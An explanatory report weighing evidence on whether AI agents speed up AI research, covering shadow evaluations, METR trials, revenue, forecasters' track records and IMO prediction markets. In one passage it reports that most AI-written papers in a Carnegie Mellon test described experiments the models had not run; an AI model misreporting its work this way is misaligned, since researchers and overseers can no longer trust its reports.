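OpenAI reports that its researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of its main internal support channels, and that one support team has ended its office hours. OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. Although this isn't an outside test, it is some of the more convincing evidence from OpenAI because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how much the agents help.

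OpenAI's researchers still gave people most of the credit for the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and post-training (the later stages of training) credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the initial training said they had developed ideas with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

Developers also publish individual success stories. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers multiple weeks, but that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, doesn't mention this. METR (2026) warns that such reports are biased toward successes and that it is hard to compare AI's contribution with the human effort involved. *When AI Builds AI*,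 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### Six days and $3,000

Kirgis and colleagues studied what an agent does with a whole research question, using the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character.

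An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 in model credit, computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

Both authors rejected the papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled, the writing very hard to follow and some conclusions unsupported.

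However, the agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents lacked judgment. They began with ideas much like the original authors' ideas, then gave up the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when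 they needed to change the research. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* puts their spending at $1,130 and $1,235, so they had plenty of money left to make those changes.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. If half of an agent's papers deserved acceptance, it would still get two rejections in a row 25% of the time. The low scores and the similar mistakes in both runs are more informative than the number of rejections. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, produced nearly all the same mistakes, so the first harness probably wasn't their main cause.

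The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The standard was also high, as NeurIPS usually accepts only about a quarter of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could judge them. But their essay for a general audience, published in AI as Normal Technology, is titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a very broad conclusion to draw from two questions. Its subtitle, "Early evidence from two case studies", is closer to what they found.

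The alternative is to submit AI-written papers to reviewers who don't know who wrote them. That removes the graders' bias, but a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

A later, broader test covered newer models in other sciences. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the experts who supplied the problems. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because the models described work they hadn't done.

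GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers without violations, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four, while the other six systems had at least one violation in every paper. An analyst who generalized from Claude Opus 4.8, one of those six, to all agents would have underestimated Astra. However, Astra also judged the papers, including its own. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so its lead needs confirmation from another judge.

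In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 had hidden or misrepresented its experiments. The two tests used different tasks and definitions of misconduct, so neither result shows how often the model misreports its work in general.

Agents do much better when someone else sets the goal and a computer can measure progress toward it. Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power for AI training, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from 3,290 steps and tried to approach the human record of 2,600 without using the internet. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and the winning runs combined techniques similar to published ones.

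Agents that fail a shadow evaluation could still speed up AI companies' research a lot if most progress comes from improving results on measurable targets. If progress depends instead on a few new ideas, even very fast engineering may help much less. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on each kind of work.

### Do programmers finish sooner?

To measure how much time AI saves, a researcher has to compare tasks done with and without it. People tend to use AI for the tasks it suits, so a simple comparison can be misleading. A randomized trial avoids this by choosing at random which tasks are done with AI.

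*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for, usually the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

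The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 80. This is a strong reason to distrust surveys that ask staff to estimate how much faster AI makes them.

The trial is much weaker evidence about programmers today, because it tested early-2025 tools with people who already knew their code extremely well and so had less to gain from help than newcomers would.

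In February 2026, METR published results from a follow-up. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain, with intervals from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

METR thought the real savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. If a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, the total saving is 25%. But if the programmer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Someone who still cites the 19% slowdown as the effect of AI on programming is relying on old models and ignoring METR's later results.

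### From code to finished products

Even if AI speeds up coding, the product may not be finished much sooner. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part took.

If writing code takes a share p of a project's time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, a 100-hour project might have 30 hours of writing code, 20 of review and 50 of other work. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the project takes 73 hours, which is 1.37 times as fast. If the AI also produces so much code that review takes twice as long, the project takes 93 hours, and the team saves only 7 hours instead of 27.

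Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for this loss in software generally. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that they found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. The 180% is a maximum, so comparing it with the 30% may exaggerate the loss. Still, a company that reports only how much code its AI writes is using the measure on which AI's effect looks largest.

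The extra software may still be useful despite the missing downloads. People have limited time to try new programs, and a better version of an existing program may help its current users without attracting new ones. Software that a company writes for its own staff may never have a public release. But someone who claims that AI has made programmers nearly three times as productive needs to show what users got from the extra work.

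OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labor. Both figures measure effort, including time agents spend on dead ends, and not whether the research produced better models.

Progress in the models themselves has been steadier. iXBT reports that capability has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is about 17% higher, but the two cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the real change could be smaller or larger.

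This doesn't show that AI has barely helped. As METR points out, an analyst would first have to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and extra computing power. The measure also lags, because it captures an improvement only once a model incorporates it. Agents' work in October 2026 may not affect a released model until 2027. Progress might also have slowed without AI as the easier improvements ran out, in which case AI has kept the trend going.

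### Does revenue prove that AI is useful?

Revenue is good evidence that many buyers find AI worth its price for something, but it doesn't show which tasks the AI does or how well. Some people go further and treat the billions of dollars customers spend as proof that AI works. Spending is stronger evidence than praise because it costs the customer money, and customers who keep paying after months of use have also had time to discover the product's faults.

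Buyers can also be wrong about the benefit. Anthropic said its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August of that year, and programmers were some of its most important customers. METR ran its first trial during those months, mostly with Anthropic's models, and found that the programmers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. People who believe AI saves them time have reason to renew a subscription even if they are wrong. The trial covered only 16 people, and other customers may well have saved time, but no one could tell from the revenue figures alone whether they did.

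Revenue can also rise much faster than the amount of work AI does. For a company that charges by the token:

revenue = customers × tasks per customer × tokens per task × price per token

Suppose the number of customers doubles and each one gives the AI as many tasks as before. Suppose also that newer agents use five times as many tokens per task and the price per token halves. Revenue then rises fivefold while the number of tasks only doubles. The extra tokens may produce better answers, or they may go to failed attempts and repeated checks.

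At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median OpenAI researcher's token use rose from $1,500 a day in September 2026 to $2,400 a day in October. This 60% increase doesn't mean that the agents became 60% more useful in a month. The researchers also don't pay for the tokens, so their use is weaker evidence of value than a customer's would be.

OpenAI tried to measure that value by asking staff hypothetical questions about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. According to iXBT, 101 people took the survey, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

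New customers may be experimenting, or buying because their competitors do. Their spending then runs ahead of what the AI can do for them, and may fall when contracts come up for renewal. Spending can also lag behind what the AI can do. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly, even though the company made them. Ordinary businesses also have to get security approval, train their staff and change how they work. By August, it was clear that low usage in January hadn't meant the agents couldn't do much.

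More specific customer data would help separate these explanations. Revenue follows useful work much more closely when customers pay only for tasks completed to their satisfaction than when they pay for tokens. Renewals after a price increase would also be informative if they came from customers who had compared their costs with and without AI. Total revenue combines these customers with those still trying the product.

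## How much weight does a source's track record deserve?

When analysts can't test a claim themselves, they often judge it by who is making it. A good track record supports only new claims of the same kind, though, and it matters much less once somebody has checked the new claim directly. For example, Dario Amodei has predicted rapid AI progress for years, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has doubted it for at least as long. Both limits apply when analysts compare how often each has been right.

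### Results, products and forecasts

A source can be accurate when it reports measured results but not when it describes its products or makes forecasts. Elon Musk missed his predicted dates for self-driving cars by years. Yet when Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, it got almost exactly the published score. The same comparison supported Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the model's LM Arena rating was misleading.

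One reason for the difference is that more people check some statements than others. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, expresses trust in precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because more safeguards there prevent falsehoods, but little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on simple questions of fact.

Skeptics make claims about products too. In December 2024 the commentator Ed Zitron claimed that generative AI's products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year". Readers could check this immediately because it was about the past. Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, considers it plainly false.

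### How to score a record

The analyst should list every checkable claim the source made in a given period before looking at how any of them turned out. Otherwise the list will overrepresent the famous hits and misses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made such a list of his own forecasts. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

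The analyst also needs to set the criteria in advance, including how to score a partly correct claim, because a grader who set them afterward could influence the result. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. For the ten most recent forecasts, it counts two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so its success rate for that year could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how much a partial hit is worth.

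Vague claims belong on a separate list. For example, Gary Marcus wrote in *Review of past predictions* that 2025 "could well be the year" in which the valuations of major AI companies start to fall. No outcome could prove that wrong. A quick way to spot such claims is to write down the opposite and ask what evidence would favor it. The length of the list also matters, because a source with three correct predictions and forty unfalsifiable claims has rarely risked being wrong.

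A perfect record on very few claims may just be luck, so the last step is to pull small samples toward the middle. One way to do this is the beta-binomial model. It represents the analyst's uncertainty about a source's true success rate with a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose average is a / (a + b). After s successes in n claims, the distribution becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s), and the estimate is:

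(a + s) / (a + b + n)

Starting from Beta(2, 2) is like giving every source two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures. A source with one success in one claim gets 3/5, or 60%, instead of 100%. A source with nine in ten gets 11/14, or 79%. A source with 90 in 100 gets 92/104, or 88%, because the four imaginary claims hardly change the estimate. The standard deviation, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, is 20 points after the single success and 11 points after nine in ten.

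A source's success rate depends partly on how easy its claims were, so it can't be used directly as a likelihood ratio. A rate of 79% means odds of about 3.7 to 1 that a claim from the source is true. If half of all claims of that kind are true whoever makes them, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the source's word multiplies them by 3.7. If three quarters are true, the odds start at 3 to 1, and the source's word multiplies them by only 1.2.

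### Amodei on AI-written code

On March 10, 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve, according to the transcript in Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). A photo caption in Fortune (2025) left out the "may" and had him saying that AI would be writing all code within a year. Using the caption to assess his track record would therefore mean grading a forecast he didn't make.

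Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. A little over seven months later, Redwood Research read the forecast charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and judged it probably false. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged, based on public interviews and private conversations with employees. If one-off scripts counted, the share was probably closer to 90%, but that is hard to measure. The forecast was much less accurate as a claim about all professional programmers.

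Redwood Research also estimated how much one such miss should reduce trust in a forecaster. It read Amodei as giving about a 65% chance that AI would reach the 90% mark within six months, which left 35% for what actually happened. Suppose a doubter had given the actual outcome 75%. The ratio is 0.75 / 0.35, or about 2.1, so an analyst who had trusted the two equally should now favor the doubter by about two to one, which is a real but modest shift. Forecasters often express this ratio as a base-2 logarithm, here 1.1 bits.

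Amodei's later statements seem worse than the prediction, because he was describing his own company in the present and could have looked up the number. In September 2025 he put the share at "70, 80, 90%". Later he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. He added only after Benioff followed up that it held on many teams, "not uniformly".

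By May 2026, 14 months after Amodei's forecast, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, by the company's own count. The share may still have been below the 90% he predicted. Amodei was wrong about the date, but it would also have been wrong to conclude from his miss that AI would go on writing only half of Anthropic's code.

At the same event, Amodei made a bigger prediction that is still to be tested. He said, with 70% or 80% confidence, that models would be as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields within two, three or maybe four years. Graders will need to watch how much leeway they give him. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a trend over many years, but a six-month forecast with two years of leeway could hardly fail.

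### Forecasts that come true late

Musk's predicted dates for self-driving are easy to grade. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened on time. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Two misses in two claims give an estimate of 2/6, or 33%.

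Musk also guessed in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus quoted this to bet against it, and later announced that it had failed. Few people would disagree, but "smarter" has no agreed test, so the prediction belongs with the vague ones.

A simple count of hits and misses treats a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with enough numbers and dates to measure how far events lag behind it. In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that the quantities they had forecast were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace held, an event that the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take about 37 months (24 / 0.65).

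The forecasters had an interest in grading their own scenario favorably, but they still found that it had predicted faster progress than occurred. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* was harsher about the year's forecasting, joking that people in AI had revised their timelines "before the ink dried". Still, revising a forecast in response to new evidence is good practice, as long as the grader also scores the original version.

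### The skeptics' records

At the start of 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the year, sorted by confidence. He later reported that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions were correct, which gives a beta-binomial estimate of 18/21, or 86%.

Many of Marcus's 17 predictions were easy, however. He predicted that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce that year. Four of the 17 are nearly the same prediction, that models would still hallucinate, reason badly and be unreliable, and that agents would be unreliable too. If someone who simply predicted no big changes would have got 15 right, Marcus's 16 would be very little evidence of special insight. His forecast that no system would solve more than four tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage was riskier, and he counts it as correct.

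Marcus deserves credit for also publishing his mistakes. He admits he was "flat out wrong" about investors, since he hadn't been sure OpenAI would raise more money at all, let alone at a valuation above $150 billion.

In a much larger scoring, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, the GitHub user davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT judge 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts on the evidence up to March 2, 2026. Marcus did best on specific, technical criticisms. No human verified the verdicts, and in a discussion on frontpage, the dataset's creator acknowledged that having a language model score claims about language models is circular. The headline figures come from Claude's judgment, without a published list of the evidence for each verdict.

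A source's track record also depends on when it is scored. In March 2026, Marcus's warnings of a financial crash looked wrong. On November 16, his *Game over, man* (2026) said that the bubble seemed to have popped and that Oracle's shares were down about 61% since September 2025, when he had called its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". The Nasdaq index fell 10% that week, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). But on November 24, Jared's *AI Bubble Update* cited a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who thought that at most a "mini-bubble" around data centers and chips had burst, and shares had just jumped on news about Nvidia's chief executive. Marcus had warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, but a warning without a date is hard to ever score as wrong.

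Even if he proves right about the bubble, that would be little evidence of what the models can do. NHPR attributes the fall to higher interest rates, the midterm election results and turmoil at Nvidia, and the models could do the same work after it as before.

Zitron's financial forecasts have gone badly so far. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu points out that Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, and concludes that Zitron is wrong about roughly everything. Luu discloses his own investments and past positions, which helps readers allow for bias. He also says that the first time he tried to watch Zitron's talk, he closed the video after 90 seconds because he found so much nonsense in it. He was therefore hardly neutral, and the revenue figures are more persuasive than his overall verdict.

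### The same forecasts with two grades

A forecaster's track record can depend more on who grades it than on what the forecaster wrote. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy. Luu explains that this figure includes 115 of 147 predictions graded as correct and another 12 graded as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu graded the same predictions and got 7%.

| Forecasts | Who graded them | Verdict | Estimate from Beta(2, 2) |
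|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei on 90% of code | Redwood Research | Miss | 40% |
| Marcus, 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 | Marcus | 16 hits | 86% |
| State of AI Report, 69 forecasts | State of AI Report | 33 full hits | 48% |
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions | Kurzweil | 127 hits | 85% |
| Kurzweil, the same predictions | Luu | 7% hits | 8% |

These forecasters' claims differed so much in difficulty that the table doesn't rank them. The State of AI Report's 48% may well reflect more skill than Marcus's 86%, since the report aims to make about ten falsifiable predictions a year and its latest list includes an AI-led theft of a leading lab's model. The graders also all knew whose forecasts they were grading.

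Strictness alone can hardly explain such a large gap between Kurzweil's two grades, so the graders must have read many of the predictions differently. In a separate exercise, volunteers found slightly more than 10% of his predictions impossible to decide. *Assessing Kurzweil* concludes that he was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". An analyst who can't regrade a whole record should at least regrade a random sample.

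### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

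Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which his site listed as open only because he hadn't known about the papers. Weil deleted his post.

Sellke and Weil described the same result, but only Sellke's wording was accurate. GPT-5 had done something useful by finding solutions that the list's maintainer had missed. Someone who dismissed the whole episode would have overlooked a real ability to search the literature.

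Eleven months later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The Erdős case was a good reason to be more cautious about the announcement, but only a weak one once the Lean code was out. Suppose an analyst gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand and would normally assign an OpenAI announcement a likelihood ratio of 3, but lowers it to 2 because of the Erdős case. Suppose also that outsiders' checks of the code would pass 95% of true claims and 1% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 95.

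| | Ratio of 3 for the announcement | Ratio of 2, after the Erdős case |
|---|---|---|
| After the announcement | 25% | 18% |
| After outsiders check the Lean code | 97% | 95% |

The old mistake therefore mattered mainly during the few hours between the press call and the release of the code. After that, anyone could check the proof, so an analyst had little reason to reject the theorem because of Weil's deleted post.

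The Erdős case deserves more weight in judging whether a result is new, because that is what Weil got wrong and Lean can't check it. His error was a good reason to search the literature and ask specialists who else had been working on the problem, and priority did become the most bitter dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof. It was also a reason to read OpenAI's exact words, though a formal paper usually gets more internal review than a social media post.

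### When an old record misleads

People remember embarrassing errors better than routine successes. Suppose a company made 50 checkable claims and 45 were true. The beta-binomial estimate is 47/54, or 87%. An analyst who remembers all five failures but only five of the successes will arrive at 50%. Conversely, a skeptic who is famous for one correct warning will be overrated. Listing every claim before making the estimate prevents these errors, but it takes far more work than recalling an anecdote.

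Records also go out of date. Researchers leave, managers change the review process, and incentives shift, as Anthropic's probably did when its shares began trading. One remedy is to halve a claim's weight each year. Nine successes in ten claims from two years ago then count as 2.25 in 2.5, and the estimate falls from 79% to 65%.

Long-range forecasters have barely any track record to judge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, finds that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to measure forecasters' accuracy. (Language models drafted most of the text, under human direction.) Punishing every miss would make this shortage worse. Redwood Research worries that executives will respond to criticism like its own by avoiding specific predictions, and wants people to praise those who make such predictions and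 admit when they were wrong.

A source's track record counts most when nobody else can check the claim. Outsiders can't inspect the records behind Anthropic's 26% figure for the research that Claude "leads", so they have to rely heavily on how accurately the company has described its own work in the past. Amodei's remarks about AI-written code are a reason to discount that figure. But Anthropic published it with a definition and a method, so it deserves a smaller discount than something its chief executive said in an interview.

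## Can forecasts and prediction markets settle which gains are real?

In a forecasting question, people predict whether an event will happen, under rules set in advance for what counts as a yes. The forecasts show how much a result surprised informed people, and the rules prevent anyone from redefining success afterward. But the resolution settles only the question as worded. When two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, some questions about Olympiad gold resolved to yes, others to no, and one stayed open.

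### How a question resolves

Whoever writes a forecasting question chooses its wording, sets a deadline, and names the evidence or person that will decide the outcome. Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities or dates without staking money. Manifold uses play money, and Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Traders on these three markets buy shares that pay 1 unit if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 0.20 corresponds roughly to a 20% chance.

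Resolution is the decision on how a question came out. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually decides. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome, which stands unless another person disputes it. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* describes a two-hour window for disputes, with each side typically putting up about $750. If there is a dispute, holders of a crypto token vote for about two days, and people with more tokens get more votes.

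### What does a price move measure?

A price move implies a likelihood ratio, which is the odds after the news divided by the odds before it:

likelihood ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

If a price rises from 20% to 60%, the odds rise sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. This means traders treated the news as six times as likely to appear if the answer is yes as it would be if the answer is no. The ratio is 2.25 for a rise from 80% to 90%, and 5.2 for a rise from 1% to 5%, which is nearly as large as for the rise from 20% to 60%.

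The market's reaction to an announcement isn't separate evidence, just as news stories written from one press release aren't independent of each other. An analyst who starts at 20% and gives the announcement a likelihood ratio of 3 reaches 43%, and can keep that estimate or adopt the market's 60%. Also multiplying by 6, the ratio implied by a market move from 20% to 60%, would count the announcement twice and give 82%, which is too high.

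The price also measures the chance of a yes verdict, which can differ a lot from the chance that the AI can do the task. Let a be the chance of a yes verdict if the capability claim is true, and b the chance of one if it is false. Then:

price = a × P(claim is true) + b × P(claim is false)

The table compares two invented rules, for an analyst who gives the claim a 50% chance.

| Who decides | a | b | Fair price | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
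|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resolver accepts the developer's word | 0.95 | 0.50 | 73% | 66% | 9% |
| A strict outside body must certify the result | 0.15 | 0.01 | 8% | 94% | 46% |

If a question resolves yes under the strict rule, that is strong evidence that the gain is real. A no is almost no evidence against it, because true claims usually fail to qualify too. Under the lenient rule, a yes adds little to the developer's announcement.

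### Two gold medals in 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold. The IMO's own graders marked Google's proofs, and the organization's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former medalists mark its proofs independently and agree unanimously on each score, and it published the proofs. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that OpenAI's score is credible mainly because the proofs are public, so somebody would probably have spotted an error that cost points.

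Forecasters had expected gold much later. The same post gives median predicted dates, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029, then 2028, and then 2026 in July 2024. In February 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared their estimates of the chance of a gold by 2025. Christiano put it at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%.

Austin, a Manifold user, turned their disagreement into a market on the site, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Traders had bought at more than 80% earlier in 2025, but by July 12, a week before OpenAI's announcement, the price had fallen to 45%. Two systems succeeded soon afterward.

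The traders may have had good reasons. One of them pointed out on another market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, that leading language models had scored less than 5% on the 2025 US olympiad, whose problems also require full proofs. But that test covered public models, while Google and OpenAI used unreleased ones, and traders can't easily account for what nobody outside a company knows. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the result surprised even many of the company's researchers.

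The surprise doesn't measure the size of the gain either. Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024, so a system needed only one more to reach a typical gold score. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress because, by bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. With a slightly easier sixth problem or a harder third one, the same models could have scored very differently.

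*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* disagrees about the importance of the result, because general-purpose language models wrote the proofs without tools, while AlphaProof was a specialized system. Both arguments can be right. Most markets were about whether any kind of AI would win a medal, so their prices contained no separate forecast of whether a general-purpose model would do it without tools.

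### One event, several verdicts

The main Manifold market was to resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and it apparently resolved that way. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, a small market on several competitions, resolved to yes for mathematics. But Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved to no on July 29. Its creator would have counted a model that outside safety testers could use before the contest, but not a company's internal system.

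Polymarket traders bet about $1 million on whether an AI would win a math olympiad in 2025, according to Struct's trade tracker, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. The market's rules required one of two outside projects, the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, to demonstrate that an AI had won. In the last recorded trades, a "no" share cost 99.9 cents, so the market almost certainly settled as no. According to Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, Kalshi's rules also relied on the IMO Grand Challenge, together with the trading firm XTX Markets.

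The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest began. In 2022, Yudkowsky had already called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" to a correct verdict. Neither Google nor OpenAI had released its system, which is probably why the market on Polymarket resolved to "no".

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) explicitly stated the same condition, so it stayed open after the contest. Its 296 forecasters later estimated the date as August 15, 2026.

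| Question | What a yes required | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | Apparently yes |
| Manifold, several Olympiads | An AI reaches gold, in the author's judgment | Yes |
| Manifold, accessible models | The model was available to outsiders before the contest | No |
| Polymarket | One of two outside projects demonstrates a win | Apparently no |
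| Metaculus | The winning AI is open source | Still open |

These verdicts are all correct. The "accessible" market depended on whether people outside the company could get the model that did it, and the Metaculus question depended on whether they could download and rerun it. An analyst who cites a resolved market should quote the condition that decided it, because readers could otherwise take "the market resolved to no" as evidence that the proofs were wrong.

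### Verdicts that rest on the developer's word

Christiano wrote unusually detailed rules for conceding his side of the bet. The AI had to exist before the contest, work within the students' time limits and submit one final proof per problem. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report only the one that won gold. But he expected companies that tried the problems "to do their own grading", and he would accept a company's conclusion if it looked defensible. He would also give a company the benefit of the doubt on whether it had adjusted the system after seeing the problems, if it made the attempt within a week.

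On the stricter Manifold market, a trader objected that the public couldn't verify such conditions, so "we'd just be taking the AI developer's word for it". The market's author replied that he knew of no verification rule that would prevent cheating without excluding real results from unreleased systems. That was a reasonable choice for a market about whether AI could do the task, but it means a yes resolution gives an analyst little independent evidence about how the AI did it.

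The mathematician Terence Tao explained why those conditions matter. A team of students who might not reliably win bronze could win gold if they had several days per problem, worked together, or let their team leader submit only the best of six answers. The leader could also quietly withdraw the team if nobody solved anything. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company hadn't disclosed beforehand.

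Official grading makes Google's score more trustworthy than a score from graders the company chose, but a grader who reads a finished proof can't tell how much computing went into it. Google did disclose that it had given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems.

Naming a referee before the event also helps, because neither bettor then judges the evidence alone. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the two sides used conditions similar to Metaculus' without the open-source requirement, and agreed on a third person to settle any dispute. This arrangement doesn't give the referee access to the model.

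### A price of 15% for something AI can already do

Polymarket used the same wording for its 2026 Olympiad market. A "yes" share once cost 82 cents, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* later showed a price of 15 cents, which means the implied odds had fallen by a factor of about 26.

Google's and OpenAI's systems had reached the gold standard a year earlier, so the low price is much easier to explain as doubt that either outside project would certify a winner than as a decline in AI's mathematical ability. If traders were 99% sure that AI could reach that standard and thought a success had a 15% chance of being certified, a fair price would be just under 15%, which would badly understate their confidence in AI's ability.

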